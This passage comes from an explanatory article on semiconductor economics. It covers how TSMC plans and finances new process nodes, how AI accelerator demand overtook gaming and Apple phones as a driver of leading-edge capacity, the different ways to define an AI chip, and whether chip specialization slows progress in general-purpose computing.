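# How AI demand came to drive chip roadmaps, and what slowing AI would do to other computing

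## How chip generations are planned and paid for

Chipmaking advances in generations, which the industry calls nodes. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and lets them run faster or on less power, and phones, PCs and supercomputers improve partly by moving to newer nodes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC labels its recent nodes N3 and N2, for 3 and 2 nanometers. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out that such labels name a generation and do not give the size of every feature. After N2 the labels switch to angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, as in A16 and A14. A full step brings a smaller improvement than the names suggest. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said A14 would run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power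 at the same speed, with close to 20% more circuitry per unit of area.

For decades, buyers of PCs, games and phones paid for these steps, and AI researchers used the resulting chips. AI data centers are now the main source of growth at the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in volume production. In October 2026, amid calls for the leading American AI companies to slow down, the market analyst Zavier Wong said that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers paced their spending (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). It is harder to say whether people who buy chips for other purposes would feel it too. That depends on how companies plan a node, build it and recover its cost.

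### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built mainly for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia designs its accelerators but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC dominates the foundry business and has about 90% of the world's advanced-node production, according to the research group Epoch AI. Accelerators are only part of what it makes. In its annual account of 2025, TSMC reports that it manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers, including makers of cars, digital TVs and game consoles.

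The foundry prints circuits onto wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches across at the advanced nodes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies (a die is one finished rectangle of circuitry), and a 3-nanometer wafer costs a customer between $17,000 and $22,000. Testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks.

The memory comes from other companies. Phones, PCs and servers keep their working data in DRAM. Accelerators use a form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose makers stack the dies so that the memory can sit right beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three producers of HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* puts HBM at about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries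 288 gigabytes of it, up from 141 in the earlier H200.

TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and fixes that layer to a base. The memory must therefore be available before packaging starts. Packaging, final assembly and testing take around eight weeks, and a failure during these steps can ruin both a working processor and working memory.

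Epoch AI roughly assumes that an accelerator's logic die is made about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and that CoWoS packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, with the HBM bought before that. Elsewhere it uses 10 weeks for logic, within a range of 8 to 14, counting from the completed wafer, and its FAQ gives 12. The wafer entered the factory earlier still. Dies can also wait for packaging. SemiAnalysis reported that when Nvidia was first increasing output of its H100 accelerator, it ordered wafers well ahead of need and stored them at TSMC until the packaging lines had room. Even with such waits, getting from a wafer to a sale takes months, compared with the years it takes to get from an idea for a node to a wafer.

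### Who sets the roadmap

A roadmap gives the planned order and dates of future nodes, memory generations and packaging methods. Chip companies need one to coordinate their schedules. A toolmaker must have the right machine ready when the foundry needs it, and a phone company starts designing a processor long before any factory can make it.

From the 1990s until 2016 the industry did much of this planning in public. Engineers from competing chipmakers, toolmakers and universities wrote joint planning documents. The best known, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, set targets about fifteen years ahead and flagged those that nobody yet knew how to reach. The engineering society IEEE has published a successor since then. But few companies are left at the leading edge, and buyers now plan around those companies' dates. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts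 one supplier of the lithography machines that print leading-edge logic (the Dutch firm ASML), three suppliers of essentially all HBM, and one firm with close to 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC for leading-edge logic but are well behind.

TSMC's N2 process entered volume production at the end of 2025. Its A14 process is due to enter risk production, the early runs before a process is fully proven, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Two variants, A13 and A12, follow in 2029. According to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language transcript of the company's October call, TSMC will adopt High-NA EUV, the next type of lithography machine, only from 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. A toolmaker can therefore have a machine on sale years before its largest customer considers it worth using.

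How much capacity to build at each node is a separate and less certain decision. TSMC asks its customers, and their customers (mostly cloud companies), what they will need, then compares the answers with its own view of the market. Wei said in July that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because each chief executive plans to win. So TSMC also checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in a warehouse. By October it was sending its own staff to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. Forecasts of AI data center construction now directly affect how many factories TSMC builds.

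### Why a node needs large buyers early

Most of the cost of a node comes before the first sale, and a finished factory (fab) costs the same whether it runs full or half empty. TSMC spent NT$246 billion (about US$8 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue. Its capital spending, on fabs and the tools inside them, is far larger, with $60–64 billion budgeted for 2026, 70 to 80% of it for advanced process technologies. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend more over 2026–2028 than in the three years before.

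A simple formula shows why volume matters so much:

cost per good die = (F ÷ Q + c) ÷ (d × y)

F is the fixed cost of the node, Q the number of wafers the foundry makes over the node's life, c the running cost of one wafer, d the number of dies on it, and y the yield, which is the fraction of dies that work. If a hypothetical node has a fixed cost of $30 billion, spreading it over 3 million wafers adds $10,000 to the cost of each. Spreading it over 1.5 million adds $20,000, before the foundry pays for chemicals, power or staff. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the full price of a 3-nanometer wafer is also $20,000.

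Low yield makes a node's early years harder. Engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers and studying what went wrong, so yield tends to rise with output, and the first wafers are the worst. TSMC's accounts partly reflect this. N2 rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, while gross margin slipped from 67.7% to 66.4%, which the company attributed mainly to the N2 ramp. It expected the ramp to reduce gross margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year, partly offset by other gains. Depreciation of new tools also weighs on the margin, so these figures don't isolate the effect of learning, but they do show that a new node lowered profitability while customers wanted all the chips they could get.

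A buyer who takes many wafers early, at a high price, therefore helps later customers, because nodes stay in production for years. In 2025 TSMC's 3-nanometer process was in its fourth year of volume production and its 6-nanometer process in its sixth. TSMC was using its 7-nanometer family, earlier a technology for 5G phones and high-performance computing, to make chips for cars and consumer electronics. The maker of a car chip gets a process that somebody else has already paid to debug. The early buyer has to be large, willing to pay, and fairly sure to come back for the next node, but it doesn't have to be an AI company.

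Demand also has to be believable years ahead. Developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, Wei said in July, adding, "There are no shortcuts." The factory accounts for much of that time. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to ramp up. On this schedule, a node whose development began in 2026 would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033, so whoever approves it has to guess at demand in those years.

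Not all of the money is committed that early. TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July, but Wei declined to give analysts a firm timetable because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. Demand can also lead TSMC to add capacity at an existing node instead of introducing the next one sooner. TSMC usually stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, 张 reports, but it is now building more 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. So a rise in TSMC's capital spending doesn't by itself mean that the roadmap is moving faster, and if TSMC cut spending, it would not have to cut the next node first.

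### Funding the next node, competing for today's wafers

AI demand affects general computing, which here means phones, PCs, games, ordinary servers and scientific machines, in two ways that people often confuse. AI purchases help pay for the next node, which other products will later use. But AI chips also take wafers, memory and packaging that those products could have used today.

AI chips compete with other chips for manufacturing capacity only when factories are full. In the H100 period, SemiAnalysis found TSMC's 5-nanometer lines running below 70% of capacity because sales of PCs, phones and non-AI server chips had slumped. Nvidia had no trouble getting wafers, and its orders used tools that would otherwise have stood idle. By July 2026, capacity had become scarce. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, and that packaging capacity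 was so short that it was limiting his customers' growth, while a memory shortage was raising costs for makers of consumer devices. Competition also varies by input. The four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only about 12% of 3-to-5-nanometer logic.

A fall in AI demand can help other chip buyers now and hurt them later. For example, a hypothetical foundry can make 1 million wafers a year at its newest node. AI companies and other buyers each want 600,000, and the foundry serves the AI companies first because they pay more. It puts everything it earns above running costs into the next node, which will cost $40 billion. If AI orders then fall by half, other buyers can get all the wafers they want, and the foundry has to lower its prices because buyers no longer have to queue. This leaves it with less money for the next node.

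| | Strong AI demand | AI demand halved |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI, per year | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Wafers for other buyers, per year | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Earned per wafer above running cost | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Earned per year | $8.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Time to fund the next node | 5 years | about 6 years 4 months |

Phone and PC makers are better off this year because they get 200,000 more wafers at a lower price. But they would have been moving to the new node in year five, and now they must wait another 16 months. They lose overall only if having the better chips on time would have been worth more to them than five years of cheaper, more plentiful chips.

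The example assumes that the foundry pays for the node out of current earnings, and that assumption matters a good deal. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, roughly two years of its capital budget, so it could keep paying for A14 through a bad stretch. But it could not easily justify a fab for customers who had stopped ordering. Funding for the roadmap therefore depends more on expected orders than on this year's cash, and a drop in AI spending that TSMC thought was brief should affect the roadmap less than one of the same size that looked permanent. Other buyers might also replace some of the lost volume, because cheaper wafers would bring in products that had stayed on older nodes.

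Few dispute that chipmakers would lose sales if AI slowed. The question is whether users of general computing would get later, more expensive or weaker chips than if AI kept growing, even after they benefit from the wafers, memory and factory space that AI gives up. The answer may differ between games consoles and supercomputers, and between 2027 and 2032.

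## How AI went from a small buyer of chips to the largest

Sales to gamers funded the development of the chips that AI researchers first used. By 2026 AI companies were the dominant customers at Nvidia and probably the largest at TSMC. At TSMC, they bought huge volumes of chips made on existing nodes before any of them became the first to use a new one. This sequence affects what the roadmap would lose without them, because the customers a foundry needs to launch a node can be different from those that help it expand production.

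### Neural networks on gaming cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws the image in a game by doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network takes mostly the same kind of work, because it involves many multiplications that can be done at once. From 2007 Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers run general calculations on its gaming cards. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor.

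Three years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network they had trained for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards. Nvidia had launched that card for gamers in 2010, and TSMC made its chip on a 40-nanometer process. The researchers needed no special hardware, and two cards were too few to affect any company's production plans.

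AI remained a minor market for several more years. In Nvidia's fiscal 2016, which ended in late January 2016, gaming brought in $2.8 billion and data centers $0.3 billion. Some of the data center revenue came from scientific computing unrelated to AI.

### Data centers overtake gaming at Nvidia

Nvidia's annual reports give these figures, in billions of dollars. The total includes smaller markets such as cars and design workstations.

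| Fiscal year | Gaming | Data center | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 |

Nvidia's data center revenue first passed its gaming revenue in the quarter ending July 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. It would not have done so without Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia had just bought, which supplied roughly 30% of the data center revenue. Gaming moved back ahead in the next quarter and stayed there until early 2022.

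Fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which Nvidia earned more revenue from data centers than from gaming. Part of the gap came from a slump in gaming, as PC sales fell after the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners stopped buying cards. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last quarter of that fiscal year, so data centers overtook gaming before the boom in generative AI. The boom then tripled Nvidia's data center revenue the next year.

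In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion, of which $51.2 billion came from data centers. A year later, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion, or about 93%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia takes in as much from data centers in about seven hours as it did in all of fiscal 2016.

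Gaming revenue also grew, but far more slowly. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* reports that it was 30% higher in the quarter to October 2025 than a year before, and fiscal 2026 was a record year. Gaming is harder to isolate in more recent figures, because the results that NVIDIA (2026) published in August divide sales into data centers and "Edge Computing", which combines PCs with workstations, cars and robots. Edge Computing revenue rose 27% year on year in the quarter to July 2026 and 42% in the following quarter. Revenue can also grow because each card costs more, so these figures don't show how many cards gamers were able to buy.

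The gap between gaming generations also changed little, at least up to early 2025. New GeForce families came out in 2018, 2020, 2022 and January 2025. But gaming chips no longer came first. Nvidia moved its data center chips to a yearly schedule. In 2020 it put its A100 data center chip on TSMC's 7-nanometer process, while Samsung made that year's gaming chips on a less advanced 8-nanometer one. The 2025 gaming family used the same class of process as the 2022 family.

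### Apple as TSMC's launch customer

While Nvidia was changing, TSMC still planned its new nodes around Apple's phones. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes how this began. TSMC's capital spending averaged $2.4 billion a year between 2005 and 2009. In 2013 it committed $10 billion to 20-nanometer capacity, mainly because Apple promised to fill it. Apple had also talked to Intel, whose chief executive thought the volumes were too small to justify the low margin. An Apple executive even suggested that TSMC cut its dividend to pay for the fabs, but TSMC was able to borrow the money.

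By the same analysts' estimates, Apple spent $2 billion at TSMC in 2014 and $24 billion in 2025. Its share of TSMC's revenue peaked at 25% and then settled at 20%. At the newest node its share was much higher: more than half of each launch since 20 nanometers, and nearly all of some. TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years in advance, which is the kind of early and dependable demand that a new node needs. (Apple was less dependable at the very start. In 2015 it gave Samsung over 60% of the orders for that year's phone chip.)

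Phone chips also suit a young process because they are small. If defects fall on a wafer at random, a larger die is more likely to catch one, and the yields of two die sizes are related like this:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

If half of the dies measuring 100 square millimeters work, only about 0.4% (0.5 to the power of 8) of dies eight times that size would work, and an accelerator die can be about that large. Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's N3 yield above 80% for a die of 150 square millimeters. At exactly 80%, the same calculation gives about 30% for a die of 800 square millimeters. Designers do better in practice because they add spare circuits and sell chips with the faulty parts switched off. Still, a company with very large dies has good reason to let another company use a new manufacturing process first.

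AI companies may have built on phone packaging as well as phone silicon. TSMC introduced CoWoS, the packaging method that accelerators use, in 2012. In 2016 Apple paid for the development of InFO, another TSMC packaging method, which made iPhones thinner. Kundojjala and colleagues credit InFO with creating the advanced packaging industry that accelerators now depend on, which seems too strong because CoWoS came first. Apple's orders did make TSMC a large-scale packaging company. By 2025, CoWoS brought in more than twice as much revenue as InFO.

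### Accelerators move to N3

The gap between iPhones and Nvidia's accelerators in adopting a new manufacturing process had grown from two years to three. iPhones used 7-nanometer chips from 2018, and Nvidia's A100 followed in 2020. iPhones moved to 5-nanometer chips in 2020, and the H100, made on a version of that process, followed in 2022. iPhones moved to 3-nanometer (N3) chips in 2023, and the first production shipments of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators followed in 2026.

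Other AI companies began using N3 a little sooner, and then nearly all of them were using it at the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, traces the move. N3 began earning revenue in 2023, and its early customers made phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, so wider use came with a cheaper revision, N3E. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel all used the node for consumer chips. Google was producing its TPU v7 on N3 during 2025, and AMD chose the node for the MI350X. Amazon's Trainium3 started entering the fabs in early 2026, and that year Nvidia began to replace Blackwell, a 5-nanometer-class product, with Rubin. The processors and network switches used with the accelerators also moved to N3.

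Chiam and colleagues estimate that all these kinds of AI products together take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These figures come from a model, and other estimates conflict with them. Two months earlier, Kundojjala and colleagues at the same firm did not expect Nvidia to use more N3 wafers than Apple until the last quarter of 2027. If AI takes 86% that year, Apple can have at most 14%, and Nvidia would almost certainly pass it sooner. Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, gives Apple alone 37% of N3 in 2026, which leaves very little for Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel if AI has close to 60%. AI's share rises fast in all three accounts, but none is precise enough to show in which month AI became the larger user.

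TSMC's actions broadly support this account. It is building more N3 fabs, and in January it said it was also converting 5-nanometer capacity to N3 where necessary.

### Has Nvidia passed Apple?

On its earnings calls, TSMC divides revenue by node and product type but doesn't name customers, so ranking them depends on outside estimates. Bajarin, a technology analyst, projected in January 2026 that Nvidia would bring TSMC about $33 billion that year, or 22% of its revenue, and Apple about $27 billion, or 18%. He expected Nvidia's spending to grow by 47% and Apple's by 20%, which implies that each spent about $22.5 billion in 2025. That same month, Kundojjala and colleagues still called Apple the largest customer.

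So Nvidia probably moved ahead in 2026, and its lead may well be wider than Bajarin projected. He used TSMC's forecast of close to 30% revenue growth for 2026, which TSMC raised in July to slightly above 40%. Chips for AI data centers account for most of the improvement, while phone revenue has grown more slowly than TSMC's total revenue.

Apple, however, buys wafers at the newest node, while Nvidia has usually bought wafers from one or two nodes back, plus a great deal of CoWoS packaging. A dollar from Nvidia therefore does less to help TSMC start a new node than a dollar from Apple, even if it adds as much to TSMC's profits.

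Nvidia has nonetheless taken on part of Apple's old role by promising money years ahead. Apple's purchase commitments to manufacturers reached $71 billion in 2022 and stood at $56 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. No phone company has ever given chipmakers advance orders on that scale, though Nvidia's totals cover many suppliers besides TSMC and the latest jump came mainly from multi-year memory contracts.

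### Which products led each node

The table shows who used each node first and when AI accelerators began using it. The entries for A16 and A14 show plans. These TSMC nodes are unrelated to the Apple phone chips of the same names. HPC is TSMC's label for high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, PCs, game consoles and servers.

| Node | Volume production | Leading early products | Arrival of AI accelerators |
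|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | iPhones | Nvidia A100, 2020 |
| N5 | 2020 | iPhones, then Macs | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| N3 | Sales from 2023 | iPhones and Macs | Google TPU v7, 2025; Nvidia Rubin, 2026 |
| N2 | Late 2025 | Phones and HPC, with Apple at about 48% | Compute dies of AMD's MI400 |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 | HPC | From the start |
| A14 | 2028 | Phones and HPC, with Apple at about 67% | Probably from the start |

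Kundojjala and colleagues estimated the Apple percentages. They call N2 the first node in a decade on which Apple is not the dominant customer, though they still expect Apple to be the largest. AMD could move to N2 early because it builds the MI400 from several smaller dies. Only the compute dies use N2, while the supporting dies stay on N3. By the yield formula above, splitting the chip this way avoids much of the yield loss of a single huge die.

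A node may be designed for different customers than the ones who use it first. TSMC sells each generation in several versions. It describes N4X, N3X and N2X as focused on HPC, with the highest clock speeds in their families, and lists N3E and N3P among its technologies for premium phones. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, and Trainium3 and Rubin use N3P or a derivative. The accelerators now filling N3 therefore run on versions that TSMC also offers to phone makers, so N3 would plausibly look much the same if accelerators had never moved there.

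TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) recommends the A16 node for "specific HPC products" with complex signal routes and dense power networks. The node's main new feature is supplying power from the back of the wafer. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16 altogether, which would make it TSMC's first recent node that phones don't use.

A14 again serves makers of both phone chips and HPC and AI chips. TSMC said in July that both groups were showing strong interest and that customers' first designs were ahead of schedule. The original version doesn't deliver power from the back of the wafer. A12 adds that feature a year later, so phone makers don't have to wait or pay for something that mainly benefits data centers. A13 shrinks A14 designs to 97% of their original dimensions, which saves about 6% in area, and its design rules are compatible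 with A14's so that customers can reuse their work.

### How far AI drives the roadmap

People who say that AI drives the roadmap may mean that it causes TSMC to develop new nodes, that it pays for more capacity, or that it determines how a node works. The evidence is much stronger for the claim about capacity than for the other two.

N2 entered volume production in late 2025. If a technology takes five to seven years to develop and ramp, as Wei says, work on N2 began between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT and when Nvidia still got less revenue from data centers than from gaming. TSMC therefore can't have started N2 in response to the AI boom. By the same estimate, work on A14 began between 2021 and 2023, so AI could have influenced the later decisions about it. A16 shows clearer signs of AI demand, although other HPC products can use it too.

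TSMC was slow to increase its spending on capacity in response to AI. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. It rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. TSMC now expects AI accelerators to add more revenue than any other product through 2029, and expects phones and its other markets to grow too. When asked in January whether the AI demand was real, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it."

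AI demand also arrives as a node is becoming more profitable. Bajarin says a node barely breaks even in its first two years and earns high margins by the fourth or fifth. Accelerators joined N3 in its third and fourth years, and he expects them to help lift its annual sales from about $25 billion to $40–50 billion. TSMC expected N3's margin to catch up with the company average during 2026. Phone and PC buyers thus supported N3 through its expensive early years, and AI buyers are supplying much of the profit that can pay for N2 and A14.

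That profit matters more over time because each new node costs more. TSMC says the capital needed for each thousand wafers of monthly N2 capacity is "substantially higher" than for N3, and that A14 will need more again. Apple's $24 billion in 2025 would have covered less than 60% of TSMC's capital spending that year, even if none of it had gone toward making Apple's chips. This comparison understates how much phones could support, because TSMC would need far fewer fabs without AI customers. But it suggests that phone makers alone would struggle to pay for the present rate of expansion.

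AI demand may even be moving phones to new nodes sooner. Chiam and colleagues expect customers who can't get enough N3 wafers either to keep selling old products for longer or to move straight to N2, and they think the shortage is already speeding up some phone makers' plans to switch. If so, Apple and its rivals would still appear as the lead customers for N2, but partly because AI companies had bought up so much of the N3 supply.

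Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that TSMC now has two anchor customers: Apple, whose predictable volume justifies new fabs, and Nvidia, which adds most of the growth in profit. Up to N2, this fits the record better than the idea that AI drives everything. Whether it holds afterward depends a good deal on the A14 node. They predict that Apple will take 67% of A14, but those chips won't reach volume production until 2028, and their firm's view of N3 changed substantially between January and March 2026.

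## Deciding where AI chips end and general-purpose chips begin

Any estimate of AI's share of chipmaking depends on which chips count as AI chips. For instance, the estimate that AI products take just under 60% of N3 output includes the processors and network switches that work alongside accelerators. Counting only the accelerators would give a smaller share. TSMC's HPC category combines accelerators with PC and server processors, so it doesn't show how much output goes to AI. Anyone who wants to limit AI chips without limiting other computing also has to decide which chips count.

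### Three ways to draw the line

AI chips can be defined by design, location or workload. A definition by design covers chips whose circuitry is mostly designed for neural network arithmetic, whatever their owners use them for. A definition by location covers everything inside an AI data center, including CPUs, memory and switches. A definition by workload covers any chip, but only while it trains or runs an AI model.

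| | By design | By location | By workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server CPU in an AI rack | General | AI | AI while it supports a model |
| Gaming GPU | General | General at home, AI in an AI data center | General during a game, AI if the owner runs a model |
| Laptop processor with a neural accelerator | General | General | Mostly general |
| Supercomputer built from AI GPUs | AI | General | General for simulations, AI for training |

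The server CPU may be the same model a bank buys to run its accounts. But an AI company that cancels the rack also cancels the CPU, so a chip's location is the best guide to the orders chipmakers would lose. The two gaming cards that Krizhevsky and his colleagues used in 2012 were AI chips only by workload. Workload comes closest to what people usually mean by "using chips for AI", but it can change from hour to hour and outsiders can rarely observe it. Legal limits tend to rely on design because officials can check a chip's specifications, and this approach covers the supercomputer but not the server CPU.

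These definitions are easy to mix by accident. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* expects generative AI chips to bring in about $500 billion in 2026, roughly half of all chip revenue, from about 20 million chips. The unit count covers accelerators. Deloitte starts with one leading company's 800,000 wafers, assumes 20 chips per wafer, and scales up for the rest of the market. The revenue figure seems to cover more. Deloitte raised it from $300 billion after an industry body added $175 billion to its forecast for all chips, an increase that Deloitte attributes entirely to AI demand and that presumably includes memory.

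Deloitte also puts AI chips at about 0.2% of all units, although 20 million out of the 1.05 trillion chips sold in 2025 is closer to 0.002%. Neither percentage is much use for judging demand at the leading edge, because most of the chips counted are cheap ones, with an average price of 74 cents. Deloitte infers from the low volume that a fall in AI sales probably wouldn't leave fabs idle. That may be true of chipmaking as a whole, but it seems very unlikely for N3 if AI takes more than half the wafers.

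### How the categories are merging

Phones had circuits for neural networks well before the data center boom. Apple's iPhone X and Huawei's Mate 10 included them in 2017. By 2018, general-purpose CPU cores covered less than 20% of an iPhone chip, and most of the remaining processing area went to specialized circuits for graphics, motion sensing, neural networks and other tasks. PC makers followed. In 2024 Microsoft required any machine sold as a Copilot+ PC to have a neural accelerator capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second.

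Shipments can exaggerate how much AI phones and PCs do. If every new laptop had a neural accelerator that filled 5% of its processor and ran for a tenth of the time the laptop was on, AI would account for 100% of laptop processors by shipments, 5% by area, and 0.5% by area and time together. Phones use their accelerators for tasks like recognizing faces and improving photos. But when someone asks a chatbot a question on a laptop, the model usually runs in a data center, not on the laptop's accelerator. Phone and PC processors have therefore come to resemble AI chips more in their design than in what drives their sales. If companies built fewer AI data centers, phone makers would still want these accelerators and might even use them more.

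The case for merging AI and general-purpose chips into one category is stronger for CPUs. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said that agentic AI was causing a "resurgence in the role of CPUs in AI data centers". Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks in many steps and use other software to do so. CPUs run the programs that an agent writes and handle any file searches or database queries it needs. Wei expects them to increase demand for silicon beyond what accelerators require. He said that almost all CPU designers are TSMC customers, whether they use the x86, Arm or RISC-V instruction set.

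The return of CPUs has already made TSMC's figures harder to interpret. In January the company forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a percentage in the mid to high fifties each year for five years. When an analyst asked for an update in July, TSMC's head of investor relations also asked whether "AI accelerator" included the CPUs that agents use. Wei replied that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger", but he didn't give a number or define the term.

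Scientific computing is also moving toward AI hardware. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that three institutions would base their next supercomputers on Vera Rubin, its platform for AI data centers: the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. One rack can perform 7 quintillion low-precision AI operations per second but only 5 quadrillion at the precision that most simulations use, a ratio of 1,400 to 1. Some of what these institutions do is AI by any definition, such as training a model to replace a slow part of a simulation. But they also run many older programs unrelated to AI, on chips designed mainly for AI data centers.

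### The case that specialization slows other computing

If the categories are merging, money spent on AI chips should benefit nearly everyone. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argued the opposite. They thought computing was splitting into a fast lane, where users with specialized chips would improve quickly, and a slow lane for everyone else. Their reasoning runs as a loop:

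1. Many kinds of users buy the same general-purpose processors. Their money pays for better ones, which attract more users.
2. Progress becomes slower and more expensive, so users with large budgets and suitable tasks switch to specialized chips.
3. The cost of the next general-purpose processor now falls on fewer buyers.
4. With less money coming in, manufacturers improve general-purpose processors more slowly.
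5. Slower improvement gives another group of users a reason to switch, and the loop returns to step 2.

The rate of improvement matters because a buyer who waits can get a better general-purpose processor. Thompson and Spanuth cite official US price data showing that processor performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. Suppose a specialized chip lasts eight years and costs as much as two general-purpose processors, each used for four years. At 48% a year, the second processor is 4.8 times as fast as the first, so the specialized chip has to beat an average of 2.9 times the first processor's speed. At 10% a year, the average is only 1.2 times, so a specialized chip that doubles performance becomes a good purchase, though it would have been a poor one at 48%.

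Some users can't switch to specialized chips, which suit tasks that break into many parallel calculations, follow a regular pattern, need little access to memory and tolerate low precision. A bank's transaction database meets few of these conditions, because customers' requests arrive unpredictably and the order of two withdrawals can matter. Other users have suitable tasks but are too few to pay for a chip of their own. Users who have already switched may be slow to return to general-purpose chips, since they would have to rewrite their software.

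### What shared factories change

Step 3 assumes that users who leave general-purpose processors stop funding improvements to those processors, but that depends on where their new chips come from. In a footnote, Thompson and Spanuth expect specialized chips to use older manufacturing processes and stay in service longer, which would reduce demand for new leading-edge fabs. AI accelerators have done nearly the reverse. New generations come out every year, and they use a growing share of N3. Wei said in July that CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators all use the same kind of leading-edge technology at TSMC.

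In the earlier hypothetical, a node has fixed costs of $10,000 on each of 3 million wafers. If the buyers of a third of those wafers switch from CPUs to specialized chips on an older node, the fixed cost rises to $15,000 per wafer for the remaining buyers. If they switch to accelerators on the same node instead, the fixed cost stays at $10,000 per wafer, and it falls if they then buy more wafers than before, as AI companies have.

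The original argument fits a company such as Intel better than it fits a foundry. Intel designed its processors and made them in its own fabs, and Thompson and Spanuth calculate that it spent $183 billion on research and new facilities from 2008 to 2017. When a customer bought an Nvidia accelerator instead of more Intel CPUs, TSMC got the wafer order instead of Intel. But TSMC also makes AMD's CPUs, so it keeps the order when a customer replaces one with an accelerator made at TSMC. Foundries also make specialized chips easier to launch because, as McKinsey's *Domain-specific architectures and the future of compute* points out, a start-up can use the most advanced manufacturing without investing in capacity itself.

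The 2019 paper's forecasts have had mixed results. Thompson and Spanuth projected that the leading edge would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032, and TSMC is already close to that position. They also expected rising costs to force manufacturers to slow the release of new nodes dramatically within about ten years. So far the slowdown has been modest. TSMC went from N7 to N5 in two years and has since taken, or plans to take, about three years for each full step. AI revenue may have helped limit the slowdown. If so, the loop could begin in earnest when AI spending falls, because the fabs would lose those orders altogether.

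Shared fabs don't spread design costs, so a company that designs CPUs still has to recover those costs from people who buy CPUs. Even with access to a new node, a chip's designers may use the extra transistors for only some customers' work.

### Double precision on AI chips

Scientists have run into this last problem with double-precision arithmetic, or FP64. Double-precision numbers use 64 bits and hold about 16 significant decimal digits. Many simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, often 8 or even 4 bits long, and a chip of the same area can do far more calculations at that precision.

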